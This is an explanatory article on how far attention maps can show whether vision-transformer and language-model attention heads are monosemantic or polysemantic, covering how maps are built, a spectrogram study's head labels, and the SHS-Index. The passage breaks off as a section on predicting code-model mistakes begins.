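# Monosemantic and polysemantic attention heads, and how far attention maps can tell them apart

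## Attention heads, attention maps and the two senses of "monosemantic"

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models and many image models. For each position in its input, a head takes a weighted mix of information from other positions and adds the result to that position. Even a small transformer has more than a hundred heads, and researchers want to know what each one is for. They call a head monosemantic when it has one meaning or role, and polysemantic when it has several unrelated ones.

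An easy way to classify heads as monosemantic or polysemantic is to look at their attention maps, which are pictures or tables of the weights a head uses on one input. A head looks monosemantic if its weights fall on one recognisable part of a photograph, and polysemantic if they fall on several unrelated parts. Researchers disagree about how much one can conclude from an attention map, partly because of what a head computes and partly because "monosemantic" has two meanings in this literature.

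### One head, step by step

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible, cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as a token. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so an image 224 pixels square with 16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. The vision transformer also adds a CLS (short for "class") token, which corresponds to no part of the image and whose final state the model uses for its prediction, bringing the total to 197. The network keeps a vector for each token, and each layer adds something to these vectors. In the version called ViT-Base, each vector has 768 numbers, and there are 12 layers with 12 heads each,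 or 144 heads in total.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the arithmetic inside a head along with the transformer. The token vectors are the rows of a matrix X. The head multiplies X by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce the matrices Q, K and V. Their rows are the query, key and value vectors for each token, which are shorter than the original token vectors and have 64 numbers each in ViT-Base.

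To find how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It then divides by √d, where d is the number of components in each vector, because dot products tend to be larger when vectors have more components. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push the next step into a range where the training signal almost vanishes.

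The next step is the softmax, which turns the scores for one query into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For all tokens at once:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Each row of A sums to 1. Row i holds token i's weights on every token, including itself, and people say that i "attends to" j when the weight on token j is high. Language models that produce text from left to right mask later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights 0.

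So far the head has only produced weights. It now uses each row of them to average the value vectors, and multiplies that average by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, which turns it back into a vector of full length:

output = A·V·W_O

The model adds row i of this output to the vector it keeps for token i. (Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step slightly differently, joining the results of all heads end to end before one big multiplication. The sum is the same if each head has its own slice of the big matrix, and that version makes single heads easier to discuss.)

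*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates this computation into two parts. With Q, K and V written out in full, the formulas are A = softmax(X·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Xᵀ/√d) and output = A·X·W_V·W_O. (The paper writes vectors as columns, so its matrices appear in the reverse order.) The query and key weights appear only in the formula for A, and they form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights are used only after A has been computed. They form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the attended positions and writes to its output.

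"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify analyzing where a head attends separately from what information it moves. Suppose we run the model once, save every head's attention weights A, and run it again with those weights held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the rest of the computation is then linear in the input tokens, and we can study it without considering queries and keys.

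Because the QK and OV circuits work separately, a head that helps a language model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's output depends only on the token attended to, so the head can't favor "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the small models they analyzed.

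An attention map shows A, which the head's own OV circuit does not affect. A bright patch marks a large weight, but the information the head moves from that token also depends on the token's value vector. Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight but contribute little content.

### From a matrix to a picture

For one image, a single head of ViT-Base produces a 197 by 197 table of attention weights, or 38,809 numbers. A heat map laid over the image can show only 196 values. Anyone who draws one has to choose which weights to keep or how to combine them, and that choice can change what the head seems to respond to.

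Take an invented image with only three patches, a dog, a ball and some grass, plus the CLS token. Each row gives the weights of one attending token:

| Attending token | on CLS | on dog | on ball | on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| ball | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| grass | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total received | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.00 |

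Three accurate pictures of one head on one image can show it attending to different things. The CLS row shows attention to the dog, the grass patch's row shows attention to the ball, and the column totals show attention to the grass.

The CLS row is a common choice for image classifiers because the prediction comes from the CLS token. This row can differ considerably from the rest of the matrix, so *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) groups heads twice, once by their CLS rows and once by the rows of their patches. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) use the column totals, which they call received attention. A token's received attention is the total weight it gets from all the queries that can attend to it. Each row sums to 1, but a column can sum to anything between 0 and the number of attending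 tokens. In a language model with a causal mask, column totals are also not directly comparable, because every token can attend to the first token but only the last token can attend to the last.

Averages are another option. Bahador (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, deleted the CLS row and column, averaged the remaining weights across patches, and rescaled the result for display so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest 1. For the invented table, this gives grass 1, the ball about 0.24 and the dog 0, so the patch that the CLS token favoured appears completely dark. Rescaling also removes the absolute level, so the brightest patch reaches 1 whether it held nine tenths of the weight or barely more than its neighbours.

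Models that take an image and a text prompt offer still more rows to choose from, because every token of the prompt and of the answer has its own row of weights over the image. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, call this choice the attention source and distinguish the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, and the tokens of the generated answer. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) uses a single row. It defines a "pointer head" as one that, from one chosen position, puts more weight on the target image than on any other image in the prompt. *GRIT* (2026) ranks heads by how much their maps change from one generated token to the next. An average over the answer would hide these changes, though one head may stay on the same part of the image throughout while another moves from part to part.

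The same rows can still be read in different ways. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) distinguishes two ways of checking whether a head attends to a marked region. The first records only whether the most attended token lies inside the region, and the second adds up all the attention weight that falls there. A head with its peak just outside the region but most of its weight inside would fail the first check and do well on the second.

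### Words made for neurons

The terms "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" come from work on single neurons. A neuron outputs one number for each input (in an image model, one for each place in the image), so a researcher can collect the inputs that produce high values and see whether they have anything in common. Some neurons respond strongly to inputs that seem unrelated. *How neural networks build up their understanding of images* (2017) described neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas", including one that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an earlier example, from the supplement of a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons.

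Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the word "polysemantic" for such cases. Their example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To rule out some subtle likeness between cats and cars as the explanation, they generated images to excite the neuron, and these contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The practical trouble is that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

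Their glossary uses "pure", not yet "monosemantic", as the opposite of "polysemantic". It also distinguishes polysemantic neurons from neurons that respond to several versions of one thing, such as a dog's head facing left or right. So from the start, a neuron has counted as polysemantic only if its several meanings are unrelated. By the time of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the contrast between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons was standard. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a monosemantic neuron strictly, as one that activates if and only if a certain feature is present. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual text example of a polysemantic neuron, one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean.

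These words are awkward to apply to heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing heads, explains why. A head's response to one input is a matrix of attention weights and a vector for every token, so there is no single number by which to rank inputs. A head also has two circuits, and one can be simpler than the other. It could attend by one rule but write many different things, or attend for many reasons but always do the same kind of copying.

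A head can also write to a token's vector in more directions than a neuron can. A neuron in the layers between the attention layers always changes the vector along the same direction, by a varying amount. A head of ViT-Base can write along as many as 64 independent directions, so later layers may still be able to tell apart unrelated information from the same head. According to *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a computation may be spread over several heads, and a head may take part in more than one computation. This possibility overlaps with what Luger and colleagues call attention superposition.

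### One region, or one behaviour

Bahador's images were spectrograms, which plot sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. The model had to locate a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises or falls over time. Bahador calls a head monosemantic if it attends only to the chirp's pixels, and polysemantic if it attends to several irrelevant regions. More generally, a head is monosemantic by region if it attends to a single semantic region within an input, and polysemantic by region if it attends to several unrelated ones.

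Luger and colleagues instead use "polysemantic" for "a single head implementing several unrelated behaviors", and they look for those behaviours across a large body of text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for a head that serves several functions depending on context. A head is monosemantic by behaviour when it follows one rule or serves one role across all inputs, and polysemantic by behaviour when it has several unrelated rules or roles. Of the two senses, this one is closer to the usage for neurons, which was always about what a unit responds to over many inputs. Both senses can be a matter of degree. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which sorts heads by what they write, describes the distinction as a spectrum.

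It would be convenient if the two senses always agreed. Four invented heads show that they can come apart in both directions:

| Invented head | Where it attends | By region | By behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-face head | In every image with a dog, the dog's face and nothing else | monosemantic | monosemantic |
| Wandering head | One compact area in every image: a face in a portrait, a kite at the beach, a road sign in a street | monosemantic | polysemantic |
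| Upright-edge head | In a kitchen, the door frame, a table leg and the edge of a sleeve; in every other image, again whatever has a strong vertical edge | polysemantic | monosemantic |
| Jumble head | A dog's ear and a lamp post in one image, a caption and some grass in the next, by no rule anyone can find | polysemantic | polysemantic |

The dog-face head and the wandering head look alike on a single photograph because each attends mainly to one compact area. Only more photographs can separate them. The upright-edge head's map of the kitchen covers three unrelated objects, so sorting heads by region would group it with the jumble head, even though "attend to vertical edges" describes everything it does.

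The table's classification of the wandering head is uncertain. The face, the kite and the sign may each have been the most colourful thing in the picture, in which case the head followed the same rule each time. Whether it is then monosemantic by behaviour depends on how broad a rule can be and still count as a single rule.

The induction head is a well-known counterpart in text to the upright-edge head. It finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. In "Ana Ruiz rang at noon, and at six Ana", such a head attends from the second "Ana" to "Ruiz" and copies it, making "Ruiz" more likely to be the next word. Elhage and colleagues found that these heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. The head follows the same rule every time, but the token it attends to may be a surname in a letter and a closing bracket in a computer program,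 so a reader who looked only at the meanings of the bright tokens would find a mixture.

Researchers can also test a head's role with an ablation, in which they remove the head's contribution, or replace it with something uninformative such as its average, and measure how the model's output changes. Bahador did this by setting the head's query, key and value weights to zero, so nothing the head adds depends on the input. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) defines a head as polysemantic if ablating it has more than a threshold effect on how the model tells apart several distinct features, such as both colour and shape. This definition is a version of the behavioural sense and doesn't involve attention maps.

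## Sorting heads by eye in a vision transformer

Bahador's spectrograms are close to an ideal case for inferring a head's role from its attention map. Each image contains one thing that matters, a chirp against background noise. The axis labels, title and colour bar (the strip showing which colour stands for which intensity) shouldn't matter. A program drew the images, so the researchers know exactly where each chirp is. Someone inspecting a map has only a few regions to choose from and can name all of them, which is rarely true of a photograph.

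Bahador and Lankarany (2025), in *Chirp Localization via Fine-Tuned Transformer Model*, describe the model and its data. They studied chirps because chirps in recordings of brain activity can mark a seizure. They generated 100,000 artificial spectrograms and trained a vision transformer to predict three numbers for each chirp: its start time, start frequency and end frequency. They started with a pretrained model of ViT-Base's dimensions and fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and learns small corrections to some of them. They applied LoRA only to the query and value weights, so the key weights kept their pretrained values. The model learned the task well, with a correlation of 0.984 between predicted and true start times.

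### From weights to labels

Bahador averaged and rescaled each head's map, leaving out the CLS token, then laid it over the spectrogram and inspected it by eye. Researchers still use similar methods. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, sums attention over the queries and excludes the CLS token, but it then averages over heads, so its maps can't be used to sort them.

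These are the labels Bahador reports, numbering layers and heads from 1:

| Layer | Head | Where the map was bright |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | axis labels, numbers and titles |
| 1 | 5 | colour bar |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5, 12 | upper-left inner corner, left edge, top edge, right edge |
| 3 | 4, 7, 11 | top corner, bottom outer left corner, left inner corner |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 8 | lower colour bar, upper colour bar, bottom axis labels, colour-bar labels |
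| 4 and 6 to 11 | several, including layer 6 head 4 | the chirp and nothing else |
| 12 | 12 | several irrelevant regions |

Bahador calls the last head in the table polysemantic and all the others monosemantic. The text and colour-bar detectors are monosemantic but irrelevant to the task, so the maps seem to show both how specialised a head is and whether that speciality is useful.

Ablation gives this reading some support. Removing a head from layers 1 to 3 raised the model's mean squared error by 0.11% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09%. For layer 6, the average was 0.34%, with a standard deviation of 0.02%. This difference would be expected if the heads that attend to the chirp contribute more to the model's accuracy.

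Both effects are very small, however. Bahador and Lankarany report test losses between 0.0347 and 0.0381 during training, on labels scaled to have variance 1. An increase of 0.34% in a loss of that size is about 0.0001, and it makes the typical error less than 0.2% larger. For comparison, the highest test loss during training was almost 10% above the lowest. The averages also compare layers, so they would be the same whichever heads Bahador had called monosemantic. A small effect doesn't prove that a head does nothing, because, as *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* points out, later heads may make up for a removed one.

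### The rows that reach the prediction

Bahador's maps leave out the CLS row, though the model's three predictions come from the CLS token. This omission makes the maps incomplete, but they are still useful in most layers. A head that only moves information between patches can affect the predictions, because the CLS token can pick up that information in a later layer.

Layer 12 is the last layer, and the prediction doesn't use the final states of any of the 196 patches. Each row of a head's weights affects only its own token, so the patch rows in layer 12 have no effect on the prediction, and fine-tuning put no direct pressure on them to be tidy. The map for layer 12 head 12, the example of a polysemantic head, averages only these rows. The head may well do something specific and useful through its CLS row, but this map can't show it.

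*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* shows how much the choice of rows can matter. The study set different parts of a head's attention matrix to zero in a pretrained vision transformer of the same size, to see which part the prediction depended on. It examined three important heads on a photograph of a macaw. One first-layer head mattered only through attention between patches. Another first-layer head mattered because of the CLS token's attention to itself, and its patch maps showed no recognisable features. The third head, in the last layer, mattered through attention between the CLS token and the patches. Its CLS row highlighted four groups of patches, which covered the blue of the bird's wings. Bahador's procedure would have deleted the important part of two of these three heads.

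Even with the right rows, a diffuse map would not establish that a head has several roles. Bahador takes the scattered weight of layer 12 head 12 as a sign that the head lacks specialisation and captures a variety of unrelated patterns. But a head whose only role was to estimate how noisy the spectrogram is would also have a diffuse map, because it would do best to attend to the whole image. Such a head could be useful here, since the noise level varies from image to image in this dataset. A head with nothing to do on a given input could also produce a diffuse map.

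### Edges that may be offsets

When patches attend to different places, averaging their rows of the attention matrix can produce a pattern that appears in none of the rows. Averaging is harmless when the patches all attend to the same place.

Suppose a head makes every patch in the usual 14 by 14 grid attend entirely to the patch directly above it, except that patches in the top row, which have nothing above them, attend to themselves. Each top-row patch then receives a total weight of 2, from itself and from the patch below. Patches in the middle rows receive 1, and those in the bottom row receive 0. Averaging divides these totals by 196, and rescaling turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0. The head produces the same map for any image, because its attention depends only on position. But the map has a bright strip along the top, so anyone inspecting it would reasonably call the head a top-edge detector.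 A head that attends one patch to the left would light up the left edge in the same way.

Heads of this kind are common. Every vision transformer examined in *Teaching Matters* (2022) had heads that attend to a point or region at a vertical or horizontal offset from the current patch.

There is some evidence that this happened in Bahador's model. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* describes a head in which every patch attends to the patch above it, and a head in the next layer that does much the same. It calls them layer 1 head 4 and layer 2 head 3, numbering layers from 0. If it also numbers heads from 0, they are Bahador's layer 2 head 5 and layer 3 head 4, which Bahador labels "top edge" and "top corner".

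A head number refers to the same head in two models only if both started from the same pretrained weights. These two models have the same dimensions, but neither paper establishes that they shared starting weights, so the match may be a coincidence. If they did share them, an attention rule based on offsets could easily have survived fine-tuning that didn't change the key weights.

A third head also fits, and it shows how rescaling can exaggerate small differences. The first-layer head that mattered through attention between patches makes every patch attend strongly to itself. Renumbered in the same way, it is layer 1 head 5, which Bahador calls a colour-bar detector. If every patch attended only to itself, each would receive an average weight of 1/196, or about 0.0051, and the map would be flat. But if colour-bar patches were at 0.0053 and all other patches at 0.0050, rescaling would turn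 those values into 1 and 0, and the head would look like a perfect colour-bar detector because of a difference of 0.0003.

One finding counts against this third match. Removing the self-attending head pushed "macaw" out of the model's five most likely answers for the macaw photograph, whereas removing Bahador's early heads had little effect. These may be different kinds of head, or finding a bright streak in noise may be so much easier than naming a bird that the model can do it with almost any head removed.

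This problem affects the labels for the chirp heads less. According to *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, patterns that depend on the distance between patches occur mostly in lower layers. In higher layers, patterns more often depend on the content of the image. In one of the basic patterns there, many patches attend to the same few targets, which an average represents well. So the averaged maps are probably most trustworthy in layers 6 to 11, where most of the chirp heads are, and least trustworthy in the early layers with their edges and corners. Looking at a few separate rows before averaging would settle most cases.

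### A colour bar, or the place where colour bars go

A head may also attend to the colour bar in every row because it attends to a fixed part of the image where the bar happens to be, rather than because it detects colour bars.

The dataset determines whether the maps can separate these possibilities. The generator that Bahador and Lankarany describe varies the chirp's start time, duration and frequencies, whether the frequency changes linearly or exponentially, and the level of noise. It has no step that moves the axes, the title or the colour bar. Bahador's *Dataset Card for Chirp Spectrograms* also mentions random sampling of the generation parameters but no variation in layout. The layout was therefore probably fixed. If so, a head that attends to the colour bar would produce the same maps as a head that attends to the strip of the image containing it.

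The arithmetic of the first layer makes the ambiguity clear. No patch has received anything from another patch yet, so the vector for patch j is a part c_j that comes from its own pixels plus a part p_j that comes from its position. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score that determines how much patch i attends to patch j is proportional to

(c_i + p_i)·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·(c_j + p_j)ᵀ

This is the sum of a term that depends on what patch j looks like and a term that depends on where it is. When the colour bar never moves, its patches always have the same p_j, so a large score could come from either term.

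Early heads in a vision transformer have enough information about position to attend to a place in the image regardless of what is there. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, studied four models of ViT-Base's size that add a learned position vector to each patch at the input, as the original vision transformer does. At the third layer they found about 20 features (directions in the model's internal activations) that each stood for a band of rows or columns and together covered the grid like a set of coordinates. Swapping these features between patches while leaving the image unchanged lowered the models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by 24 to 31 percentage points.

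Moving the layout would separate the two explanations. If the colour bar is normally on the right, the test might look like this:

| Change to the image | A head that follows the colour bar | A head that follows the place |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the bar on the left | attends to the left | still attends to the right |
| Delete the bar | loses its target | attends to the blank margin |
| Put the title where the bar was, and the bar elsewhere | attends to the bar's new place | attends to the title |

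The researcher should compare the raw weights, because rescaling could hide the loss of a target. A head may also use both cues, in which case its weight would split between the old place and the new one. Because no training image had a colour bar on the left, it would be wise to try many layouts.

Mannes and colleagues take the same idea further. They shuffle the contents of the patches but leave the position vectors in place, so any remaining spatial structure must come from position. Using this test on Bahador's heads would scatter pieces of the colour bar over the whole image. A head's attention should follow the pieces if it recognises the bar by its colours, but not if it attends to a particular place.

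The evidence is again stronger for the chirp heads. The chirp starts at a different time and frequency in each image, so the dataset already includes the test of position that is still needed for the colour bar. If a head's map stays on the chirp from one spectrogram to the next, the head can't be attending to one fixed place.

Whether a text detector in layer 1 counts as irrelevant also depends on the layout. If the axes always cover the same range, the model can work out the chirp's time and frequency from its position in the image and ignore the numbers along the axes. If the range varied from plot to plot, the model would have to read those numbers, and the text detector would be part of the solution.

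### Candidates for further tests

The maps are still useful for narrowing down which heads to test. Running the model once on an image produces the attention weights of all 144 heads, with no further training, and a person can look through 144 pictures in an afternoon. Unlike accuracy figures, the maps can also give reason to suspect that parts of a model are attending to captions or borders instead of the signal. In a medical model, an early warning of this would be useful even if half of the suspicions turned out to be wrong.

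CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can recognize text in images, which makes it easy to fool. If someone writes the wrong word on a picture of an object, the model may classify the picture by the word. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible. They added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and used the CLS row to rank the heads by how much of their attention to the image fell on the text.

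Because the text was always at the bottom, position could have affected this ranking as well as content, the same problem as with the colour-bar label. But Hufe and colleagues used the ranking only as a list of candidates for removal. They went down the list, tested each removal on images with text at random locations, and kept only the removals that made the model harder to fool. They removed at most about a tenth of the heads. Accuracy on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

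They also noticed that these heads shift attention weight onto the CLS token itself depending on whether the image contains text. Bahador's procedure would hide this completely, so a nearly inactive head would look as active as one at full strength.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) finds CLIP's text-reading heads without labels by breaking each head's activity into simpler components. It too ends with an intervention, which shifts those heads' attention away from the image patches to check that the heads carry the text.

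## Scoring attention maps with numbers

A person can sort heads by eye for one photograph, but for 5,000 photographs a model of ViT-Base's size produces 720,000 maps, and two people may describe the same map differently. A program can compute a score for every head on every image, and anyone with the same model, images and labels will get the same number. Scores therefore make sorting heads by their maps much more reliable than it was in the spectrogram study, although most scores in use don't measure whether a head has one meaning.

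### Position or content

Surveys from 2022 and 2023 already pooled maps from many images. *Teaching Matters* compared six vision transformers with different training methods, and averaged each head's CLS row over 5,000 photographs. In DINO and MoCo, two models that learn from unlabelled images, the averages for the later layers were blobs in the middle of the frame. These heads tend to follow the main object, which photographers tend to put in the centre, so in the average they look the same as heads that always attend to the centre.

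Before averaging the maps for the patch rows, *Teaching Matters* shifted each one so that the attending patch sat in the centre. This prevents false edges like those suspected in the spectrogram maps. If a head makes every patch attend to the patch above it, the aligned map has a bright spot just above the centre instead of a strip along the top of the image. A head that follows an object gives a wide blur, because the object lies in a different direction from each patch. The aligned maps revealed heads with offsets, as well as heads that attend to the patch itself, to its surroundings, or along its row or column.

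*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* separated heads that respond to position from heads that respond to content by checking whether each head's map changes with the image. It kept the strongest 1% of each head's patch-to-patch weights for 1,000 images and used them to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. A plot then placed maps with similar codes close together. For some heads, the 1,000 maps formed a tight cluster of their own, which means the head does the same thing whatever the image contains, while the maps of other heads were scattered across the plot.

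The study found 13 patterns, all built from four basic ones. Two of the basic patterns depend little on content. In the first, patches attend to themselves or to a fixed neighbour, and in the second, they attend along their own row. The other two depend on content. In the third, many patches attend to the same few targets, and in the fourth, the patches of one area attend to each other.

However, a head whose maps scatter isn't necessarily polysemantic. The maps of a head that always attends to cats' faces will scatter because the faces appear in different places, and the maps of a head that follows no rule will scatter too.

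*Teaching Matters* also compared maps with the true outlines of objects. It kept the patches that together held 60% of the CLS token's attention weight and computed their intersection over union (IoU) with the object, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For the best head in each layer, IoU stopped rising around layers 3 to 6 in all the models. In the two models that learn from labels or captions, it then fell as the maps turned into sparse repeating patterns with no apparent relation to the scene. But the features in those later layers kept improving, so a layer could still be useful when its maps scored low.

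### The SHS-Index

He et al. wanted to know why vision transformers that restrict attention to small windows do worse than those with full attention. In the maps of a full-attention model, some heads attended more to objects and others more to the background, while the windowed model's maps showed grid-like patterns and little difference between heads. They called such differences in what heads attend to semantic head specialization (SHS) and designed the SHS-Index to measure it.

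The index needs images with outlined objects, which they took from COCO, a standard collection of photographs. They label each patch as foreground or background by whichever fills more of it, and leave out patches on the boundary. Then they compute each patch's received attention r (its column total) and ask how well r separates the two groups:

AUROC = P(r_object > r_background) + ½·P(r_object = r_background)

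AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of separation. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen object patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen background patch, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a head that always ranks the object higher and 0 for one that always ranks the background higher. Since both are specialised, each head's score on an image is

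SHS = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

which runs from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. The SHS-Index is the average of this score over all images, layers and heads.

AUROC depends only on the order of the weights, so rescaling a map for display doesn't change the score. However, a tiny difference between two weights counts as much as a large one.

### Four heads on a small grid

In an invented example, a photograph is cut into a 4 by 4 grid, and a dog covers four of the 16 patches. Head A puts a weight of 0.2 on each dog patch and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 12 background patches, which get about 0.017 each. Head B puts 0.2 on each of two dog patches and two background patches, and spreads the remaining 0.2 over the other 12.

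Entropy is a common score that needs no labels. For weights w it is −Σ w·ln w, which is 0 when one patch has all the weight and highest when all patches have equal weight. It measures how concentrated the weight is, regardless of where it falls. Heads A and B have the same 16 weights in different places, so both have an entropy of 2.11, which is 0.76 of the maximum for 16 patches.

AUROC does tell heads A and B apart. Head A gives every dog patch more weight than every background patch, so its AUROC is 1.0. The 4 dog patches and 12 background patches form 48 pairs. For head B, the dog patch has the larger weight in 20 pairs, the background patch in 4, and the two are equal in 24. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (20 + 12)/48, or about 0.67. A simpler score is the share of the weight that falls on the dog, which is 0.80 for head A and 0.43 for head B. This score takes account of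 how large the weights are, but it also grows with the size of the object, so it should be compared with the dog's share of the patches, which is 0.25.

Suppose the background consists of a tree, a bench and a sign, each covering four patches, and that head B's two bright background patches are on the tree. Head C puts its four weights of 0.2 on the tree, while head D puts two of its four on the tree, one on the bench and one on the sign.

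| Head | Patches with weight 0.2 | Entropy (share of maximum) | Weight on the dog | AUROC | SHS | Largest share on any one thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | four dog | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | two dog, two tree | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| C | four tree | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| D | two tree, one bench, one sign | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

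Head C attends to one thing and head D to three unrelated things, but every score that uses the two-class mask is the same for both because the mask gives the tree, the bench and the sign a single label. A head that covered the whole background evenly and avoided the dog would get a perfect SHS score of 1.0, even though it would be polysemantic by region.

The same thing can happen in the foreground. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball, both count as foreground. A head that attends only to the dog then scores lower on the index than a head that covers both, even though the first head is the one that is monosemantic by region.

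The last column of the table uses a separate label for each thing, and it does group A with C and B with D. But someone has to label everything in the picture and decide whether the tree is one region or a trunk and a crown.

Taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC also pushes scores above 0.5 by chance. Random weights give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but rarely exactly 0.5 on any one image, and the formula counts a deviation in either direction as specialisation. On this small grid, random weights would have an SHS of about 0.64, so the 0.67 of heads B, C and D is barely above chance. Real images have many more patches, which lowers the chance level, but real maps are also smoother than random weights, which raises it.

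Scoring each map against the mask of a different photograph would give a baseline score. It would also expose heads that simply attend to the middle of the frame, where objects usually are.

### What the index found

For a controlled comparison, He and colleagues trained two 32-layer vision transformers from scratch with the same data and settings, each attached to the same small language model. One used full attention throughout. In the other, 28 of the 32 layers let each patch attend only within its own window of 64 patches. The SHS-Index was 0.606 for the full-attention model and 0.577 for the windowed one.

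Both numbers are low. In a typical image, a typical head of the full-attention model ranks object and background patches consistently in only about six pairs out of ten. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because the two designs produce maps of different smoothness, and chance alone may therefore give them different scores. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in the middle layers the average AUROC before the max step, which noise can't raise, was 0.574 for full attention and 0.534 for windows.

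The ordering was the same on three other sets of images, but the index values changed. The windowed model scored 0.613 on charts and documents, higher than the full-attention model's score on photographs. An index value therefore means little without the images and masks used to compute it.

He and colleagues then applied the index to 16 open models. The 11 with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five that mostly use windowed attention scored between 0.584 and 0.586. These results are weaker evidence than results from 16 independent models would be, because four of the five windowed models have the same vision transformer attached to language models of different sizes, and the fifth has the same dimensions. The full-attention models are more varied, with about five independent lineages, including two that involved no language model in training.

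Models with a higher index also tended to perform better. Across eight models that differed only in their attention design, the index's correlation with the average score on 22 benchmarks was r = 0.858 after 8,000 training steps. With only eight models, the 95% interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.98. After 10,000 steps, the correlation was 0.66 and no longer statistically significant, though that figure uses an older scoring of one benchmark. He and colleagues trained each model once, with one random seed, and haven't tested the correlation with a larger language model. They describe the result as a comparison between designs, not as causal evidence or a way to predict progress within a training run.

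The index can't track progress within a run. In their training records, the full-attention model's average on the image benchmarks rose from 21.5 to 40.9 between steps 2,000 and 8,000, while its index fell from 0.627 to 0.606.

A single design change could also raise one number and lower the other. One change gave each head a built-in attention sink, a term that absorbs weight without belonging to any patch. In one design with sliding windows, this raised the image average by 1.34 points and slightly lowered the index. With full attention, it produced the highest index, 0.611, but lowered the image average by 0.97 points.

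It is also unclear how much of the correlation has to do with objects. Average attention distance, which measures how far away the attended patches are and needs no mask, ranked the designs about as well as the index did. Its rank correlation with benchmark performance was 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the index and 0.52 for entropy. Perhaps the better designs let heads gather information from further away, and this produces a clearer split between object and background.

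The index has not yet been shown to be informative for single heads. Removing the eight highest-scoring heads from the full-attention model lowered performance by 1.25 points on average, and removing the eight lowest-scoring heads lowered it by 1.07. But He and colleagues say they chose these heads by AUROC. If they used the AUROC values from before the max step, the low group would contain background specialists, and the test would compare two kinds of specialist instead of specialists and generalists.

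### Predicting mistakes from the maps

Attention maps can also be scored without masks or object names. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, asked whether the shapes in a language model's attention maps predict its mistakes. They studied three StarCoder2 models, which write code, on tasks such as filling in a missing name, number or bracket in a Java file.

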